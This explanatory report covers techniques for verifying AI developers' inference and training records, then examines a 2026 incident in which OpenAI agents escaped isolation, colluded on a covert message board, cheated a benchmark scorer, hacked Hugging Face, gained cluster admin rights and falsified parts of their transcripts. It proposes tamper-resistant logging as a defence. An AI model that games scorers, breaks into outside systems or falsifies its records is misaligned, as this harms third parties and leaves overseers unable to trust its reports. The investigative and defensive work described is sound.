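Another solution is to avoid rounding differences by using only whole numbers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that does this and gives identical results on ordinary processors and graphics chips. The paper compares the software's speed with that of a slower version of the same software rather than with standard AI software, so it doesn't show how much speed a company would lose by switching.

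Auditors who can accept approximate matches can store less data. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) compresses the model's internal values into a fingerprint that still matches despite small numerical differences between types of chip. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the values themselves. However, this tolerance means a developer could cheat undetected in ways that change the values only slightly.

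### Storing the evidence

The hashes take up little space, but the developer also has to keep the records that were hashed. If each of the 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's example involved 1,000 tokens, at roughly 4 bytes of text per token, the text alone would come to about 68 terabytes a day. *IMMACULATE* has providers keep about 1 kilobyte per token, so that an auditor can check how the model chose each word. For the same number of requests, that would be 17 petabytes a day. Providers could reduce the total by deleting records after a short audit period, but inspectors would have to choose which records to check before the period ended.

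Training checkpoints are larger still. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 gigabytes. They propose keeping the weights from every step in a rolling window, which would take 81 terabytes for a window of 100 steps. Keeping every step of a million-step run would take 810 petabytes. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and recreate the steps between them when inspectors want to check older steps, but this is practical only if training is exactly repeatable.

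### Machines outside the record

Inspectors can't use taps and snapshots to check a data centre they don't know exists. To deal with this, Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so governments could count the chips as they left the factory and track each sale. Inspectors would then ask to see randomly chosen chips from the directory, which would also reveal whether the owner had secretly sold any.

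A developer could also hide work on declared machines. Cankaya suggests comparing the chips' capacity with the work in the records. If the declared requests account for only 60% of the computing the chips appear to have done, inspectors can ask about the rest.

Inspectors could also test whether a server's memory holds anything undeclared by filling it with random data, then asking for randomly chosen parts of the data and timing the replies. A server that had kept a secret model in memory would have to fetch some of the random data from elsewhere. Ordinary memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, but even a very fast solid-state drive takes around 3,000. Fetching the data from another server's memory takes perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably detect that difference.

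### Zero-knowledge proofs

The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier would make the sealed environment unnecessary, but they are slow to compute. *TensorCommitments* (2026) puts the time at minutes per request for large language models. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, a chip can produce about 108 proofs a day.

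Proving every answer is therefore impractical, but proving a sample may be feasible. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of the 200,000-chip fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, which would still allow nearly 5 million such requests a day. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond the model sizes tested with zkLLM.

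These proofs also check a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions at each step. This difference barely affects the quality of the model's predictions, but the outputs may not match the chips' outputs bit for bit. Most of these proof systems also require the developer to reveal the model's architecture.

Training is harder to prove because it involves far more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. They argue that a developer could instead hash intermediate results during training and later prove only randomly chosen pieces. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the cost of generating the proofs. They also estimate that a working demonstration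 would take about three years. Their design includes network taps, because a developer could otherwise commit to the results of a training run that never happened.

A more limited proof can link a model to a test score. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the test questions, then proves how well those weights performed. The auditor never sees the weights and doesn't need to repeat the training. Committing first prevents the developer from tuning the model to the questions, but the proof does not establish what data the developer used for training.

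### CommitLLM and audits by customers

Ordinary customers have the narrower problem of knowing which model they are paying for. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company might advertise a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but run a smaller one to save money. On 10 April, CCSD (2026), a cryptography centre at the University of Buenos Aires, announced CommitLLM, a system that lets customers check whether this has happened. Federico Carrone, Diego Kingston, Manuel Puebla and Mauro Toscano developed it with the software company LambdaClass.

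LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* describes four steps:

1. The customer downloads the public weights and prepares a secret key from them for checking answers.
2. The provider runs the model as usual and returns the answer with a receipt. The receipt commits the provider to the prompt, the model's settings, the random choices and a trace of the computation.
3. If the customer asks for an audit, the provider opens the parts of the trace that the customer selects.
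4. The customer checks those parts on an ordinary processor.

The customer doesn't need to repeat the whole computation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a table of weights by a list of numbers, and a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm can check the result. Take a very small example:

```
weights:   2  1      input: (5, 6)      result: (16, 39)
           3  4
```

The customer secretly picks two random numbers, 7 and 2, and uses them to combine the rows of the table into (7×2 + 2×3, 7×1 + 2×4) = (20, 15). The customer can do this once, before sending any requests. To check the result, the customer computes 20×5 + 15×6 and 7×16 + 2×39, which both equal 190. If the provider had returned (17, 39), the second total would have been 197.

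The random numbers must stay secret, because a provider that knew them could return a wrong result that passes the check, such as (18, 32), which also gives 190. For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, the check takes about 16,000 multiplications instead of 67 million.

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, LambdaClass reports that a routine audit of ten layers takes the customer about 1.3 milliseconds per token, and a full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. Recording the trace adds 12% to 14% to the provider's work while it generates an answer. Finalising the commitment takes additional time, which LambdaClass measures separately, and it hopes to do this step without making the customer wait. The provider must also store the trace until the audit period ends.

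Providers may be able to reduce such overhead by processing requests in batches. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a different scheme, which commits to patterns in the model's internal activity. Its overhead fell from 18.5% for single requests to at most 2.1% for batches of 32.

CommitLLM's checks allow small differences in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, because LambdaClass treats that calculation as impossible to repeat bit for bit on graphics chips. In tests on two smaller models, more than 99.8% of the values were within one rounding step of the expected value, and the largest difference was nine steps. Cankaya's results suggest that an exact check is possible if the provider also records how many requests it processed together, but the customer would then need software that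 imitates the provider's chips. CommitLLM's routine audits check only a sample of the stored information about earlier tokens.

A CommitLLM customer doesn't need a network tap because they already have the answer and the receipt, and would notice if the provider later substituted another answer. But customers can check only their own requests, not what the provider does for others or whether it runs undeclared models elsewhere.

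CommitLLM also depends on public weights, so customers cannot use it to check closed models such as Claude or Gemini. *IMMACULATE* is designed for closed models. The provider publishes a hash of its model, and the auditor demands cryptographic proofs for a random sample of requests. The proofs do not reveal the weights, but a customer cannot tell from the hash alone whether the committed model is the one the developer tested for safety.

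## The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The schemes for training and inference records assume that a developer prepares for inspectors in advance. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. The outside investigators had no earlier hashes to check the evidence against, so they had to rely on the records OpenAI gave them and on OpenAI's account of how it had selected those records.

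*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through an internal server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were running their own code on its servers by 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

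### What OpenAI gave the investigators

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

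| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | A search for signs of steps in the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | No new selection |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, for a total of about 1,300 | A search for the message board's name |

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the first set of transcripts was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack. Only three of those 15 came from agents in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back to work with a larger set.

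Wijk and colleagues ran the test again on the larger set. For 93 of 100 random messages, they found the exact action that produced the message. For six more they found only the agent, and for one, nothing. They conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite establish that, since one miss in 100 is also compatible with the set missing nearly 5% of the activity. But the larger set was clearly far better than the first.

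### Changes made after the event

OpenAI assured the investigators that it had not redacted the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction, but a careful deletion might not leave one. (OpenAI did redact parts of their published report, which raises the same questions as the redacted safety reports discussed earlier.)

A hash commitment would have let the investigators check this assurance. OpenAI could have hashed each transcript with a nonce as soon as the run ended, put each day's hashes into a Merkle tree and sent the root to METR. In August, the investigators could then have recomputed the hashes, and any passage removed since July would have caused a mismatch.

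Hashing the transcripts would have taken very little computation. If 40,000 agents each produced a 20-megabyte transcript, the total would be 800 gigabytes. A processor core that hashes 500 megabytes a second would finish in 27 minutes.

The agents might have altered the evidence too. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, it said that by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on the cluster that hosted the board. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but they can't rule it out.

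If OpenAI had sent METR a root of the board's entries every midnight, the investigators could have checked every message that was on the board at one of those times. They would still have missed the change if an agent posted a message at noon and edited it at three o'clock. OpenAI would also have needed a backup that the agents couldn't reach, because a mismatch doesn't reveal the original text.

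A commitment covers only the records that somebody thought to include. The agents had improvised their board on a server for software packages, so a rule requiring OpenAI to commit to all transcripts would not have covered it. The rule would also have had to include the server's contents or access logs.

### Missing records

Hashes of the transcripts would not have shown that the first set was too small, because all 285 could have matched their hashes while most of the relevant activity was in transcripts the investigators had never seen.

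Investigators could have detected the omission only if OpenAI had numbered every run at the start and committed to the full list. Suppose the list had 40,000 runs. When OpenAI handed over 1,300 transcripts, the investigators would have known that there were 38,700 others and could have asked for a random sample. By the sampling figures given earlier, a sample of 300 would very probably have included a participant if 387 of the other agents (1%) had taken part. If only 39 (0.1%) had, the investigators would have needed about 3,000 transcripts, which would be a lot to read because transcripts often run to millions of tokens.

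Searching every transcript for the board's name would have taken less work. OpenAI ran a search like this and gave the investigators the results. With a numbered list of commitments, the investigators could have run the search themselves on all 40,000 transcripts and confirmed that none was missing or altered.

The transcripts also had gaps. Agents work in containers, which are isolated software environments, and when a container resets, the transcript can lose the agent's most recent activity. Other transcripts ended too early. Because of these gaps, Wijk and colleagues estimate that their data captured only a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. That estimate covers only the board, not all of OpenAI's logs, so Fortune (2026) was imprecise when it asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs.

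Numbering each action would make a gap in the middle of a transcript obvious, such as a jump from entry 57 to entry 61, but it would not reveal that entries were missing from the end. If someone deletes the last 50 entries of a 500-entry transcript, the first 450 still form a valid chain of hashes. The record therefore needs a closing entry that gives the total number of entries, or regular commitments to the latest entry number while the agent is running.

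Even a complete set of transcripts and board messages would not have captured everything, because agents also passed files to one another through outside services. TechSpot cites a Reuters report that investigators found unauthorised agent communications on more than ten previously undisclosed websites. OpenAI could not have committed to another company's records, but network taps like those described earlier could have recorded the traffic leaving its own servers.

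OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. A numbered list would have shown that records from those periods existed, but it would not have given anyone the right to read them.

### Missing times

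The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for the actions in between. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct when those actions happened.

The investigators worked around this by using the current time, which agents often saw while they worked, for example in a reply from a website. They treated these moments as fixed points and estimated the times between them. To test the method, they removed each of about 139,000 known times in turn and predicted it from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the actual time, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

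This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the known times tend to be close together. Where they were sparse, the estimates were less reliable, and the worst one was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions as a check. The ten known times were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

Hashing the transcripts would not have added the missing times. OpenAI could have solved most of the problem by writing the clock time next to each action. Trusted timestamps would be useful if an auditor suspected that OpenAI, or an agent that had gained control of the clock, had changed those times.

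Timestamps can also set an earliest time for an entry if the log includes them as it grows. Suppose the logging program gets a token from a timestamping authority every minute and adds it to the chain. An entry between the 14:02 and 14:03 tokens must have joined the chain in that minute. The entry depends on the hash of the 14:02 token, which nobody could have known before the authority issued that token, and the 14:03 token shows that the entry existed by 14:03.

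### Records that were false when written

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small and obvious. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher and can't rule out that they missed subtler cases.

A hash commitment would have preserved the false passages along with the true ones, a limitation that Abak acknowledges in *AIREP*. Every transcript could have matched its hash in August, but an investigator who took a match as proof of accuracy would have been worse off than one who had no hash.

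To find false entries, an investigator needs a second record that the same agent could not have altered. Wijk and colleagues could partly substitute for this by comparing the transcripts with the message board. Hugging Face provided a more independent check by reporting that it had cut off the agents on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. Commitments would make such comparisons more reliable, because nobody could later edit one record to fit the other.

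### A recorder outside the agents' reach

One proposal made after the incident is to take record-keeping away from the environment in which the agents work. It could operate as follows:

1. A program on a separate machine carries out each action that an agent requests, and records both the request and the result. The agent has no access to this machine.
2. The program gives each entry a number and a time, adds the hash of the previous entry, and signs the new entry with a key that the agent never holds.
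3. If a container resets or a run ends, the program records that too. The earlier entries stay where they are.
4. The program regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the company.

A change to entry 12 would alter every later hash, including those already sent outside. The chain of epochs that Hess and colleagues recommended for WhatsApp's log works the same way.

An agent might still break into the separate machine and steal the key. To limit the damage, the program can use a new key for each entry and delete the old one:

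K(58) = H(K(57))

The program uses K(58) to compute a keyed hash of entry 58, which only someone with that key could produce. An agent that steals K(58) can compute the later keys and forge entries from then on. But to rewrite entry 57, it would need K(57), which it could find only by inverting the hash function. The auditor keeps a copy of the first key and can derive the others from it. The auditor could therefore forge entries too, so the regular hashes should also go to a second outsider.

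Signatures help only if people check them. Some of the agents in the July incident began signing their messages because anyone could write under any name on their board. At least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures, and 429 of the board's roughly 63,000 messages were signed. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The recording program also has to monitor events directly. If it only copies what software inside the container reports, it will sign any false reports too.

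Writing for METR, Rein (2026) argues more generally in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should protect the systems that record and display agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure, and should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted. He notes that AI agents still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. But that evidence is useful only if agents can't interfere with the tools that collect it.

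Display systems matter because a reviewer who opens a genuine log in a compromised viewer may see a false version. An auditor can guard against this by recomputing the hash on a separate computer and reading the file there.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Rein's post. It did respond to a related review by METR and Redwood Research, saying that the findings had helped to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

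### Publishing hashes at fixed intervals

In the most public version of this idea, AI companies would publish hashes of their internal agents' logs as the agents work. If an incident came to light a year later, anyone could check the logs the company released against those hashes.

One objection is that the hashes would reveal how much AI labour a company uses. With one hash per agent run, competitors could count the runs and track how the number changed. They could also see whether activity dropped at night and at weekends, which would suggest how closely humans supervised the agents.

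The company could hide the true number by mixing in hashes of random data. But it could then claim that the hash of an embarrassing run was one of the fakes, so it would have to keep the random data and open every fake hash to an auditor on request.

A better answer is to publish one hash at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. Each hash commits to the whole log so far. With an interval of one minute, the company might compute:

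```
14:00   H(nonce 1 || root of the log || 812 entries)
14:01   H(nonce 2 || root of the log || 812 entries)
14:02   H(nonce 3 || root of the log || 1,540 entries)
```

Outsiders see only three unrelated digests. Nothing happened between 14:00 and 14:01, but the new nonce conceals this. If the company reused the nonce, the first two digests would be identical, and outsiders could tell that nothing had happened in that minute.

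After an incident, the company could give an auditor the nonces, the roots and the consistency proofs, which show that it had only ever added entries to the log. For a public disclosure, it might prefer a zero-knowledge proof that a particular entry was in the log. An ordinary inclusion proof reveals the log's approximate size, because a larger tree needs a longer proof.

One version of the proposal has the company commit to a hash every 50 milliseconds, which comes to 1,728,000 hashes a day, or about 55 megabytes, and is easy to store. The short interval leaves an intruder very little time to change an entry before the company commits to it. But it doesn't date entries to within 50 milliseconds, because the baseline accuracy for timestamping authorities is only one second. The attack lasted several days, so a hash every minute would have been enough to establish the order of the main events,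 and would have taken up 46 kilobytes a day.

Even if somebody eventually breaks the hash function, the published hashes are unlikely to reveal much about the logs. A 32-byte hash can't contain a log of several megabytes, and countless different files would produce the same hash. An attacker who found such files couldn't tell which was the real log, as long as the nonce was long and secret. A broken hash function would be a greater threat to binding, so the company should commit to its old logs again with a stronger function before the current one is broken.

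A company that still considers publication too risky could send the hashes privately to an auditor or regulator. The public would then have to trust the recipient, but competitors would learn nothing.

### Preserving evidence after an incident

A developer that made no commitments before an incident can still make them as soon as it discovers the incident. OpenAI could have hashed its copy of the message board on 20 July and sent the hash to Hugging Face. This would have made detectable any changes to the copy during the weeks in which OpenAI selected data for the investigators, though it would not have shown what agents had done to the board before 20 July.

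The copy contained about 20 million entries. OpenAI gave the investigators the 1.2 million that began with "zz", the prefix that agents used for their messages, and one of its researchers helped them examine the rest. With a Merkle tree of all 20 million entries in alphabetical order, OpenAI could have shown that it had not held back any "zz" entries. These would be next to one another, so OpenAI would open all of them and the entry on either side, or show that they ran to the end of the tree. The investigators would also need to confirm that the whole tree was in order, since OpenAI could otherwise have hidden a "zz" entry elsewhere in it.

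Investigators can take hashes with them even when they can't take the data. If Wijk and colleagues had left with a hash of each dataset, a later team could confirm that it was working with the same files. The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. They caught it making errors and say they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them, so there is good reason for another team to analyze the same transcripts with a different model.

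The public may also want to check the logs. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking it to release them, with a deadline of 24 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and the office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had still not released the logs. If OpenAI releases them later, a hash held by the investigators would show whether they are the files the investigators saw in August.

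OpenAI says that after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, so the investigators couldn't test it. A hash of the weights taken at that time would let a future investigator check that they had not changed since. The investigator could show that these weights were the ones used in the attack only if the logs from July also contained their hash.

Hash commitments would not force OpenAI to hand over anything. Fortune argued for a regulator with the power to investigate such incidents and compel AI companies to cooperate. Such a regulator could require a company to commit to all its logs within hours of discovering an incident, before anyone had agreed which logs outsiders could see.
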